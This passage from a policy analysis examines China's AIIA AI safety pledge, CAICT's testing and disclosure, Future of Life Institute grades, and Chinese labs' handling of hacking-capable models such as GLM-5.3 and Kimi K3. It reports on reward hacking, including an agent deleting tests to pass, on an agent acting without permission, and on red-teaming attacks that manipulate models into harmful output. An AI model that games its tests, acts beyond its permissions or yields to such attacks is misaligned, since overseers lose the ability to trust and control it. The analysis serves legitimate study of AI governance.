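Signing a group statement is still safer than speaking alone. Zhang and Zhu signed alongside Turing Award winners and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister of China. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory helped host the 2025 meeting, and the organisers report that Chinese officials responded enthusiastically when the scientists presented the Beijing statement to them. But the executives signed by name, and under the protection hypothesis they need anonymity.

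Ya-Qin Zhang and Andrew Yao, two of the best-known figures in Chinese computer science, took part in the fifth meeting, in London in April 2026. In a statement that Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) reproduced in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the participants predicted that people with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They asked governments and developers to agree on thresholds at which a model must be tested and its release delayed, and said these thresholds should rest on "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". AIIA's pledge has no such thresholds and is not legally binding.

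### The pledge beside its signatories' leaders

The second expectation was that the pledge would go further on risk than the signatories' executives do in their own statements. The evidence varies greatly by company.

Two leaders at **Zhipu** had backed stronger statements on AI risk than the pledge their company later signed. Before December 2024, Zhang Peng had endorsed a ban on deceptive and power-seeking AI. Tang Jie, the company's chief scientist and a Tsinghua professor, had signed the Venice statement, which Futurism quotes as warning of "catastrophic outcomes" if people lose control of advanced AI or misuse it. The pledge calls only for companies to assess "uncontrollable elements".

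Both signed public appeals afterwards. The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists Tang among the initial supporters of an appeal for international limits on AI. Zhang signed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which proposed a ban that would last until there was both scientific agreement and strong public support for lifting it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong less than three months later. Zhang signed despite having good reason to be careful that autumn, because Jack Ma's speech had also preceded a planned listing, in that case by days.

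Zhang's own remarks are more restrained than the statements. On 30 September 2025, three weeks before the superintelligence statement, Zhang said that superintelligence might exist by 2030 but would probably surpass people only in some respects. Zhang also thought the concept too vague to tie to a particular date, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030*. Someone who holds that view gives up little in the short term by supporting a ban on superintelligence. Zhang also gives interviews. Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO* describes a wide-ranging conversation with the founder of the investment site Xueqiu about the evolution of AI, its applications and Zhipu's business model.

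Zhang may therefore be bolder when signing with others than when writing alone, which resembles the gap that the hypothesis predicts. But the bolder texts have Zhang's name on them. Any protection Zhang gains from having co-signers comes from their number and standing, and a text that hid their names would offer less of it.

**ByteDance** is a partial counterexample. Li Hang, its head of research, signed the Beijing statement nine months before ByteDance's cloud subsidiary signed the pledge. Li does not run the company, and a well-known scientist may have more freedom to sign scientific statements than a chief executive. Still, the authorities had blocked ByteDance's news app and forced its founder to apologize publicly only six years earlier, so the company had particular reason to keep senior staff away from sensitive subjects.

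**DeepSeek** and **Alibaba** fit the expectation better. No one from either company is on the first four IDAIS lists. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), which checked eight AI companies, also found no signatory from DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek rarely gives interviews. By promising to assess "uncontrollable elements", both companies went further than their leaders had in any of these statements.

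The gap is small, though, because the pledge contains so little. DeepSeek has also published a risk policy under the company's name, so it doesn't need a joint text to keep its founder in the background. Any company could do the same, so a joint pledge would be needlessly complicated if the only aim were to avoid personal attribution. The joint pledge also gives the company as a whole official backing and the protection of signing alongside other companies.

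No current leader of Baidu or 360 signed the first four IDAIS statements. That is very little evidence of what they say about risk, since people can talk freely about danger and still dislike petitions. Robin Li, who runs Baidu, and Zhou Hongyi, who runs 360, both speak in public often. A proper test would compare the pledge with their speeches before and after December 2024.

Only two of the first 17 signatories, Zhipu and ByteDance, had a leader or research head on the IDAIS lists up to July 2025. Most executives may have been afraid to sign, uninterested, or not invited. The last is plausible because IDAIS is a meeting of a few dozen people, not an open petition. The pledge also doesn't seem to have made executives more willing to sign. Among the 17 companies' leaders, only Zhipu's signed any of these statements after the pledge, and they had already been signing similar statements before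 it.

### Are Western executives any more outspoken?

Chinese pledges are no different from the Seoul commitments in omitting executives' names, contrary to the first expectation. SCMP and MLex both identified the Seoul signatories as companies. Google and Microsoft signed this way without any suggestion that they were protecting their chief executives from the British government, so signing as a company is not in itself evidence that a Chinese firm is protecting its executives.

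The material around the documents does differ in whom it names. The British press release quoted Zhang Peng, while CAICT's account of the July 2025 launch names officials and scientists but no company executive. That difference may depend more on who organises the event than on what executives are willing to do. The China Internet Association's data pact came with a public promise from a named chief executive. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a joint report by Chinese and foreign contributors, lists two people from Tencent and two from MiniMax in its writing group. These four are employees rather than executives, but their listing shows that Chinese companies don't always insist on anonymity when they work on AI safety with others.

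Western AI leaders often sign public appeals that few of their Chinese counterparts join. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to *AI行业一众领军人物呼吁美国政府调控AI发展节奏* (Nolan, 2026). Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, also signed, so a senior safety official at one Western company is publicly known and has expressed concern publicly. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development if necessary. They were particularly worried about AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control.

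Chinese executives had no obvious reason to sign an appeal to Washington. A fair equivalent would be for the heads of Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba to publicly ask Beijing to prepare ways of slowing their companies down. The statements that Zhang Peng, Tang Jie, Li Hang and Zhu Yibo signed address scientists, developers and states in general, and none singles out the Chinese government for such a request. This fits Yaqiu Wang's argument that Chinese business leaders leave the question of AI's limits to the state. It also suggests a narrower version of the protection hypothesis, in which executives can talk about catastrophe but avoid telling their own government what to do about it. AIIA's pledge makes no demands of the government either, so it would not help executives much in making their own.

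Zhipu was the only one of the eight companies the Future of Life Institute checked whose leadership had signed the October 2025 superintelligence statement, a reversal of the usual contrast between Chinese and Western companies. Six employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had signed, but none of those companies' leaders had. Nobody at Meta or xAI had signed. Western leaders were willing in 2023 to call reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority, but they were not willing to support a ban on superintelligence, which their companies were trying to build. Commercial interest explains that well enough, and it could also explain some of the silence from Chinese companies.

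No head of a large Western developer signed any of the first four IDAIS statements. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed the Venice and Shanghai statements. Zhang Peng is the only signatory who is chief executive of a company that builds large language models.

An executive's signature may be evidence of courage or conviction, but it is also poor evidence of a company's safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), published two months after Zhang endorsed the ban, gave Zhipu a D, with a score of 1.12. DeepSeek, where nobody had signed, also received a D, with 1.02. Anthropic, whose leaders had not signed, ranked first with a C-plus and 2.67.

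Chinese officials have made the subject easier to raise. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by an American research institute that worries about extinction from AI, cites Ding Xuexiang's speech in Davos, a Chinese ambassador's remarks to the UN Security Council and TC260's latest framework. When Xi Jinping spoke about human control of AI in July 2026, an executive could have repeated the phrase without much risk. The phrase was also broad enough for an executive to endorse without saying anything about AI that resists its operators. A contributor to DigiChina noted that an essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before Xi's speech, had used human control to include the preservation of human judgment and power.

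Few business leaders seem to have talked about AI risk at the conference where Xi spoke. *Global Business Leaders Share Views on the Future of China's AI Sector* (Peng, Ning and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of nearly 30 Chinese and foreign entrepreneurs on the opening day. Most talked about robots, industrial data, new markets and the practical uses of AI. Tony Li, who runs the robot maker Keenon, called for a framework for assessing the safety of humanoid robots, but nobody in the article warned of catastrophe. The article names no one from Zhipu and gives only the company's message that true security comes from openness.

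The article is a small and unsuitable sample for testing the pledge, since Zhipu is the only one of the first 17 signatories in it and most of the other companies in it make robots or business software. But it does show that executives were happy to be quoted by name just after the head of state had raised the subject, and that they talked about their products.

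## What signatories had to report, and what was published about each company

AIIA's pledge has no penalties, so signatories mainly had to fear bad publicity. Published evidence that a company broke the pledge can embarrass even an executive whose name isn't on it. CAICT collected the companies' answers and decided what to publish, so it largely determined how much bad publicity they faced.

### What CAICT asked for

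CAICT gave the signatories until 15 March 2025, less than three months after they signed, to describe their safety teams and the datasets they used to test models. Concordia AI reported that CAICT also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk and referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. That was an ambitious standard, since both documents tie a company's precautions to risk thresholds, which AIIA's pledge does not do.

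But CAICT wanted the answers to compile best practices for the industry, not to check whether companies had kept their promises. For that purpose, it needed good examples and could ignore any company that sent nothing useful. An inspector would have to review every company and would be most interested in those that sent nothing.

### Forty-three practices from 18 companies

CAICT and AIIA opened a website with the results around the time of the Shanghai conference in July 2025. According to CAICT, 18 companies disclosed what they were doing under the pledge's six headings, and the site presents 43 typical practices, covering subjects such as how safety teams are organised, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. A company's risk baseline would be especially useful to outsiders, because the pledge lets each company choose its own.

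Concordia AI found that the entries were brief and fairly generic, with little detail about what individual companies did. There were 43 entries, fewer than three per company, whereas one practice from each of the 18 companies for each of the six commitments would have made 108. Either most companies reported on only some of the commitments, or CAICT selected and merged their answers. Readers could hardly use the entries to check whether a particular company had kept all six commitments.

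CAICT does name companies when it reports good practices. In its January 2026 report on AI safety governance, it describes China Mobile's internal guidelines on AI risk, iFlytek's code audits of its training platform, and a Tencent tool that checks 30 kinds of AI component for vulnerabilities. All three signed the pledge in December 2024. The descriptions are specific enough for readers to ask the companies about them, but CAICT does not mention what problems the audits found or whether anyone fixed them.

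The same report names foreign companies when discussing failures, citing a lawsuit that blames ChatGPT for a teenager's suicide and another that accuses the American software company Workday of age discrimination through its AI hiring tool. Both cases were already public, so CAICT lost nothing by repeating them. Embarrassing details about the signatories would have come from documents the companies had handed over voluntarily, and if CAICT had published those details, the companies might not have shared such documents again.

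### Who has signed, and who disclosed

The pledge had grown from 17 signatories to 22 by the time the website opened, and the most recent known count, from CAICT in January 2026, is also 22. The older figure still circulates. China Daily reported that the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, highlighted voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies. The review probably relied on the original list.

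None of the five newcomers, which include Honor and ZTE, is known for a leading language model. They made the pledge more representative of the technology industry, but Moonshot AI and StepFun still had not signed it.

CAICT's report does not identify the 18 companies that disclosed their practices. If all 18 were among the 22 signatories, the other four disclosed nothing. Those four may have had no safety measures worth describing, or may have signed too recently to prepare an answer.

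### Did DeepSeek drop out?

There does not seem to have been a second round of signing, although AI Frontiers says DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments", meaning the 2025 Framework. DeepSeek's absence therefore probably doesn't show that it refused to renew its promises.

The text that CnAISDA launched in July 2025 doesn't list any companies. It was written on behalf of CnAISDA's members, which are research institutions, so it doesn't name Alibaba or Tencent either. In the announcement that Secrss reposted, CAICT promises to put the Framework into practice with "the companies that signed" (签署企业), but doesn't mention that any of them had signed a new document. Concordia AI describes the five newcomers as joining the original 17, which included DeepSeek, and CAICT's later total of 22 is consistent with no company having left.

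AI Frontiers may have meant another list, such as the companies represented at the launch, but its article doesn't include one. DeepSeek probably signed in December 2024 and remained a signatory, so its supposed absence is not evidence that it had turned against the pledge.

CAICT's report doesn't establish whether DeepSeek told the public anything through CAICT's website, but DeepSeek probably did. Eighteen companies disclosed, and at most five of them were newcomers, so at least 13 of the original 17 signatories must have disclosed. A public table of each signatory's answers would have prevented the dispute.

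### What CAICT's tests found

Outside tests are more informative than companies' descriptions of their own safety work, and CAICT runs such tests through AIIA's safety benchmark. More than 30 organisations launched the benchmark, which CAICT says uses over a million test items and more than 20 attack methods. The first version, from April 2024, was broad and included categories that ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* translates as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity".

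The published results became narrower in the year after companies signed the pledge. An update in May 2025 covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to give false answers as if they were true. ChinAI reports that all 15 models in CAICT's hallucination evaluation had rates above 10 percent, and that the rates varied widely. For models that also handle images or other media, CAICT put the rate above 30 percent. These figures are useful to a hospital or a bank, but they don't measure whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

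CAICT's tests of coding models were more relevant to severe risks. CAICT generated risky examples from pieces of code in open-source projects, then used 13 attack techniques to turn these into malicious instructions. The test set has more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages.

In July 2025 CAICT released results for 15 models from three signatories: nine from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Zhipu's GLM series and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI gives the number of models in each category:

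| CAICT's rating | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

CAICT's November 2025 research report also covers tests of 15 coding models from the same three companies, so these were almost certainly the same tests. It reports that people without expertise obtained working attack code in about a third of attempts.

Most of the results that CAICT reports are anonymous, according to ChinAI. The totals don't show whether DeepSeek made both, one or neither of the two high-risk models. Readers can work out slightly more about Alibaba. Only six of the 15 models fell outside the medium category, so at least three of Alibaba's nine must have been in it. This gives customers little help in choosing a model, and journalists no reason to call Alibaba rather than Zhipu.

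CAICT also reported that a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, which it did not name, produced harmful content at a 200 percent higher rate under attempts to manipulate it.

DeepSeek's R1 is an exception. CAICT and Ant Group jointly tested the full version and found sensitive content in 6 percent of its reasoning processes, which they called a new type of content security risk. The November report also includes a finding by Peking University researchers that a short question about the distance between two paths in a tree could make R1 reason endlessly. R1 made DeepSeek famous, so an institution determined to spare the company's founder would have had good reason to avoid naming the model.

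### The wider benchmark of 2026

CAICT released version 2.0 of the benchmark on 10 February 2026. Besides the frontier safety category, which covers deception and loss of control, it added tests for agents and for particular industries, such as energy and finance. Concordia AI called it the most comprehensive overhaul of the tests so far.

The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on users' own devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The failure to refuse matters more because an agent can act on a request as well as answer it. Concordia AI reports these results without product names and notes that CAICT has historically published its scores anonymously. Much of the frontier category was left for later, so outsiders could not immediately learn from the broader benchmark which models were deceptive or hard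 to control.

ChinAI reported in March that CAICT had invited companies to register models and products for tests in June and July 2026, including tests of coding models and AI smartphones. CAICT planned to issue certificates and publicise the results afterwards. A company that did well could expect credit, because a certificate has to name its holder. But registration was voluntary, so a company that expected to do badly could stay away.

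### An index that grades companies by name

The Future of Life Institute publishes separate grades for each company, which CAICT avoids doing. For its July 2026 index, it collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. Seven outside experts graded the companies, though not every expert graded every area. The institute gave them background on Chinese regulation so they would not judge Chinese companies purely by American and European disclosure habits.

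The table compares the three Chinese companies in the index with Anthropic, which ranked first. The scores in brackets are on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

| Area | Anthropic | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | F | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C- | C- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | D- | D- | F |
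| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | F | D- | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | D | D | D- |

Poor grades were not peculiar to China: xAI also failed overall, and Mistral came last, below DeepSeek.

The comments are more useful than the grades for comparing companies. Reviewers found that Alibaba's model did better on safety benchmarks than they expected. They credited the company with disclosing the model's tendency towards misaligned behaviour (behaviour its developers did not intend) and with properly handling an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission. They described Zhipu as more transparent than its Chinese peers but criticised it for having no clear channel for whistleblowers. A reader can raise any of these points with the company concerned, which is impossible with a pooled list of practices.

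The institute acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor safety work, which is a serious weakness in the grades. Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek answered the questionnaire, and DeepSeek's failing grade may partly reflect how little it had published. Its F for safety frameworks also predates the risk policy it published in December 2026.

Signing pledges had little effect on any company's grade. The companies without a published framework received a small increase for having signed safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference". The Future of Life Institute does not specify which commitments these were. One of its indicators covers the Seoul commitments, but none covers AIIA's pledge.

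Zhipu and Alibaba also gained slightly from having dedicated safety teams. CAICT had asked signatories for information about such teams in early 2025. A company could therefore have earned some credit abroad by publicly describing its team under its own name, but probably earned none if it only let CAICT include the description in a general list.

The index grades companies by name, but its main findings do not criticise the chief executive of any Chinese company. They criticise the Chinese companies for missing documents, weak governance and excessive deference to government guidance. By contrast, the institute found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match how their companies behaved, and it criticised Mistral's leaders for playing down frontier risks.

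Executives who say little in public give critics fewer statements to compare with their conduct. But saying little also counts against their company, because one indicator measures whether a company's leaders acknowledge catastrophic risks and communicate them to the public.

### Sparing companies or sparing executives?

If joint pledges protect executives, follow-up reporting should avoid singling out companies, and CAICT's reporting mostly did. CAICT collected information from individual companies but published it in pooled form. When it tested models from three signatories, it named the companies but did not say which of them made the two high-risk models, so no founder had to explain a bad result from that test.

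CAICT probably had other reasons for working this way. It was already anonymising scores in early 2024, months before the pledge existed, so it cannot have started in order to protect the people whose companies signed. It also relies on companies to register for tests and send in information, and publishing the worst scores by name would discourage them. Test datasets also need some secrecy, because a developer that has seen the questions can train a model to pass.

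Pooled reporting also happens outside China. CAICT describes a Singapore pilot in which companies from several countries had their AI systems tested, and the organisers published a report summarising common problems and best practices. It also says that members of the Frontier Model Forum share examples of red-teaming semi-publicly. Fear among executives isn't needed to explain why companies prefer to discuss their weaknesses this way.

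Anonymous results bring companies no praise, which also weakens the idea that they signed to improve their reputations. But CAICT described China Mobile, iFlytek and Tencent favourably and planned to issue certificates in 2026. Companies could therefore gain some recognition with little risk of public criticism, which would suit their marketing departments at least as well as their founders.

To check whether a company kept its promise to red-team every model before release, outsiders would need to know which models it tested, and when it tested and released each one. A general description of red-teaming methods contains none of this, and a score is no use unless the model is named.

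American pledges have had a similar problem. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies making public commitments should disclose how they meet them, in a form others can verify.

CAICT is better placed than outsiders to check the companies' disclosures because it has their submissions and can test their models. In the July 2025 announcement, it promised to use both disclosure and testing to put the Framework into practice. Six months later, it still described testing as something the industry could use in future to verify companies' disclosures. It suggested supervised trials and cooperation with third parties, but set no date for either.

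## What signatory companies say about risk on their own

A company that signed AIIA's pledge can publish its safety practices itself, without waiting for CAICT to do so. It can also describe a model's dangers at release, delay the release, or publish a policy, all in its own name and without quoting an executive. If the pledge was a first step towards this, signatories would have started after December 2024, and sooner than companies that hadn't signed. They would have said nothing about risk beyond the joint text if the pledge was a substitute.

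### Zhipu's two-week delay

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Zhipu held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. It published the weights on 28 August, according to *GLM-5.3* (2026) on the German site KIberblick.

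Zhipu named one risk, hacking, and published test results for it. The model card, *GLM-5.3* (the page that accompanies the download), gives results on ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks about exploiting software flaws. With a six-hour limit, GLM-5.3 completed 130 of them and its predecessor completed 39. Zhipu writes that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Axios reports that Zhipu had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities, so only the speed can have surprised the company.

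The model card presents GLM-5.3's cyber capability as a selling point rather than a risk. The card lists two improvements over the previous model, in cyber capability and coding. It has no safety section and mentions no pledge. Someone who downloaded the model in September would not have learned from the card that Zhipu had delayed its release because it was good at hacking.

Zhipu didn't cite AIIA's pledge, though it easily could have. Commitment I calls for suitable precautions when a company releases a model openly, and a delay for testing is one. Zhipu may have left the pledge out simply because it made its case partly in English on X, where few readers would have heard of AIIA. Still, this is the best example of a signatory acting on risk, and it contains no sign that the pledge prompted the action.

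The delay probably helped defenders more than it made the weights safer. Zhipu had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*. But anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the screening and monitoring, which leaves only the refusal training. Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

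### ByteDance's department and DeepSeek's agents

ByteDance is a much weaker example. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), which relies on a Chinese news site, describes a new top-level unit that ranks alongside Seed (the company's model research team) and Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok). The unit reportedly grew out of a data team that ByteDance set up in 2023. It finds, generates and cleans training data and checks its quality. Its head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok.

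None of this work is about a particular danger, and the word "safety" is as ambiguous in the department's name as in the pledge's title. Having a safety team would help ByteDance meet Commitment I, but CAICT had asked signatories about their teams in early 2025, well over a year before the news report. The report also describes an internal reorganisation, so it hardly counts as a statement by ByteDance about risk.

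DeepSeek's work on reward hacking is more technical. Reward hacking is when a model scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted. For example, an agent told to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests. Safety researchers worry about this because an agent that has learned to fool its graders may be hard to supervise once people rely on it. In October 2026, Concordia AI covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking in agents.

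But a company has a good commercial reason to work on reward hacking even if it never thinks about catastrophe, because customers don't want agents that cheat. Zhipu's model card shows how routine the subject can be. Zhipu says in its notes on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, that it removed the programs' version histories and limited the agent to approved websites to prevent cheating. It presents these steps as necessary for a fair score and draws no conclusion about risk. DeepSeek's work may reflect more concern, but AIIA's pledge doesn't mention models that cheat or deceive, and there is no known connection between the pledge and DeepSeek's work.

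DeepSeek's December 2026 risk policy is much more explicit about catastrophic risk, but it may not be entirely the company's own initiative. Graylin (in Graylin and colleagues) describes DeepSeek as now partly state-owned, so officials could have had a say in the policy.

### Moonshot, which did not sign

Moonshot AI had still not signed AIIA's pledge in January 2026. It released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. According to CAISI, American and British government testers found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations.

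On 24 October Moonshot introduced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it had reduced the model's offensive cyber abilities. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and from the simulated environments where the model practised tasks. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures.

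The reduction is modest. Even with the restriction, K3.1 Pro did better on the hacking test than its predecessor, the model whose safeguards had failed in July. Moonshot's method does have one advantage over Zhipu's delay, because the restriction is part of the weights and stays in every copy of them. Somebody could train the missing skills back in, but that takes data and effort.

According to AsiaOne, Moonshot also has a general rule that it aims not to publish the weights of any model that would push hacking abilities beyond the best that already exist. This is an aim rather than a promise, and if a competitor publishes a stronger hacking model, Moonshot can match it without breaking the rule. Still, it is a public statement about a severe risk, made under one company's name, and it is more specific than anything about misuse in AIIA's pledge or the 2025 Framework.

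Moonshot, which never signed the pledge, behaved much like Zhipu and MiniMax, which did. Zhipu delayed the release of its weights, MiniMax left some capabilities out of the public version of M4, and Moonshot filtered its training data. This doesn't prove that the pledge had no effect on Zhipu or MiniMax, since companies can take similar precautions for different reasons. Moonshot might also have been copying Zhipu, so the pledge could have influenced it indirectly. But the pledge would have had to influence Zhipu first, and Zhipu had promised much more in Seoul seven months before the pledge existed.

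### What Zhipu and MiniMax told investors

Zhipu and MiniMax, which had each signed both pledges, also had to describe risks when they prepared to sell shares in Hong Kong. A prospectus has to warn investors about whatever could seriously damage the business, and companies tend to be thorough because leaving out a known danger can get them into legal trouble. A prospectus is a useful check on documents that companies publish voluntarily, because it isn't written to make the company look responsible.

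MiniMax warned investors that third parties might misuse its models "for inappropriate purposes", that users might generate illegal or obscene content, and that wrong answers could make the company legally liable. It said it could not control how customers used its products. It mainly described harm to itself, such as lost customers, a damaged reputation or an order from the authorities to switch off a feature. The warning about misuse does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

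MiniMax was far more precise about copyright. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery had sued it over its video generator, Hailuo AI, and it put the worst case at $75 million, or $150,000 for each of about 500 registered works. It also mentioned alignment, but as something leading developers have to keep spending money on to stay competitive.

An English summary of Zhipu's prospectus, dated 30 December 2025, lists three main risks, all commercial or regulatory: competition and rapid technological change, dependence on other companies' computing power, and changing Chinese regulation. Zhipu planned to spend about 70 percent of the money it raised on research into large models, and the rest on its model platform, partnerships and investments, and general expenses. The plan has no separate category for safety, though some of the research money could pay for safety work.

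Zhipu kept up its commercial tone after the listing. In its results for 2025, the company, which is listed as Knowledge Atlas, told investors that the commercial value of artificial general intelligence equals the "upper bound of intelligence" multiplied by the number of tokens customers use. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and customers usually pay by the token. Months earlier, Zhipu's chief executive had called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

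The omission of human extinction from Zhipu's prospectus is weak evidence of the company's views, because a prospectus covers risks to investors' money. Misuse is more relevant to investors, since a model that helped criminals attack a hospital could lead to lawsuits and bans. Yet the prospectus listed competition, computing power and regulation as the main risks, and less than eight months later Zhipu was delaying a model because of its hacking ability. Its lawyers may not have asked about hacking, but Zhipu also wrote that the ability had arrived faster than it expected, so the company may not have considered hacking a major risk in December 2025.

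### First step, substitute or irrelevant?

The dates help to decide between the three accounts.

| Date | Officials | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | CAICT and AIIA launch the pledge | 17 companies sign |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping speaks about loss of control; the commerce ministry is reported to be consulting companies on foreign downloads of weights | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 |
| August 2026 | | Zhipu delays the weights of GLM-5.3 |
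| September 2026 | TC260's third framework covers catastrophic risk | |
| October 2026 | Draft export controls cover AI hacking tools | Moonshot reduces Kimi's offensive abilities |
| December 2026 | | DeepSeek publishes its risk policy |

Zhipu's delay came twenty months after the pledge, a long time for a first step to take effect. The cluster of company actions in the second half of 2026 came soon after changes in what the models could do and what officials were asking for.

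The order in which the companies acted fits their models' capabilities well. Zhipu reports that on ExploitGym, with the six-hour limit, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max solved 26 tasks, Kimi K3 solved 70 and GLM-5.3 solved 130. Of these three developers, Zhipu had by far the strongest hacking model and was the first to hold its weights back. Moonshot acted when its own next model improved. Two days before Zhipu's announcement, Concordia AI reported that the risk indices on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold as multiple models crossed a key threshold.

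Regulation explains Zhipu's delay of GLM-5.3 less well. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that the commerce ministry talked to Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu and others about whether foreign users should be able to download their weights, so Zhipu probably knew that officials were interested when it delayed the model. But it then published the weights for anyone in the world to download, which would be a strange response to a worry about exports. Leaders of Chinese AI companies also told Graylin in July that the government was not pressing them to close their models.

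Regulation is a somewhat more plausible explanation in Moonshot's case. China had proposed the export controls only a week before the company's announcement, and the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding vulnerabilities. The draft itself can't have prompted Moonshot to filter its training data, since that has to happen before or during training, but Moonshot may have anticipated the rules. In DigiChina's forum on Xi's speech, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China predicted more testing before release and stricter limits on what Chinese AI providers could release.

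The two explanations are also hard to separate. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group argued in the same forum that Chinese decision makers had treated foundation model safety as a distant concern while China's models lagged behind, and became more active as the models approached the frontier. If Lu is right, stronger models would have led to both the official attention and the companies' precautions.

The pledge may have substituted for companies' own statements about risk, most plausibly in 2025, when signatories sent their answers to CAICT, which pooled them, and Zhipu published no safety framework of its own despite its promise in Seoul. But there is no sign that signatories were more open before the pledge, so it is hard to argue that signing made them quieter. By late 2026 Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek had all gone further under their own names than the pledge required, so it was no longer a substitute,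 even if it had been one before.

The pledge therefore most likely had little or no effect on these decisions. It might have helped in ways outsiders can't see, such as giving a company's safety staff an argument for a bigger budget. CAICT also referred signatories to OpenAI's and Anthropic's risk frameworks in early 2025, and DeepSeek's policy, with its tiers and red lines, somewhat resembles them. But both frameworks were public, so DeepSeek could have read them without CAICT's help.

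When the companies discussed risk under their own names, they mostly wrote about misuse by outsiders, especially hacking. DeepSeek's policy is the exception because it also covers loss of control. Misuse is easier for a company to discuss because the wrongdoer is someone else and the company can sell the same capabilities to defenders. Zhipu did this when it announced GLM-5.3, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield".
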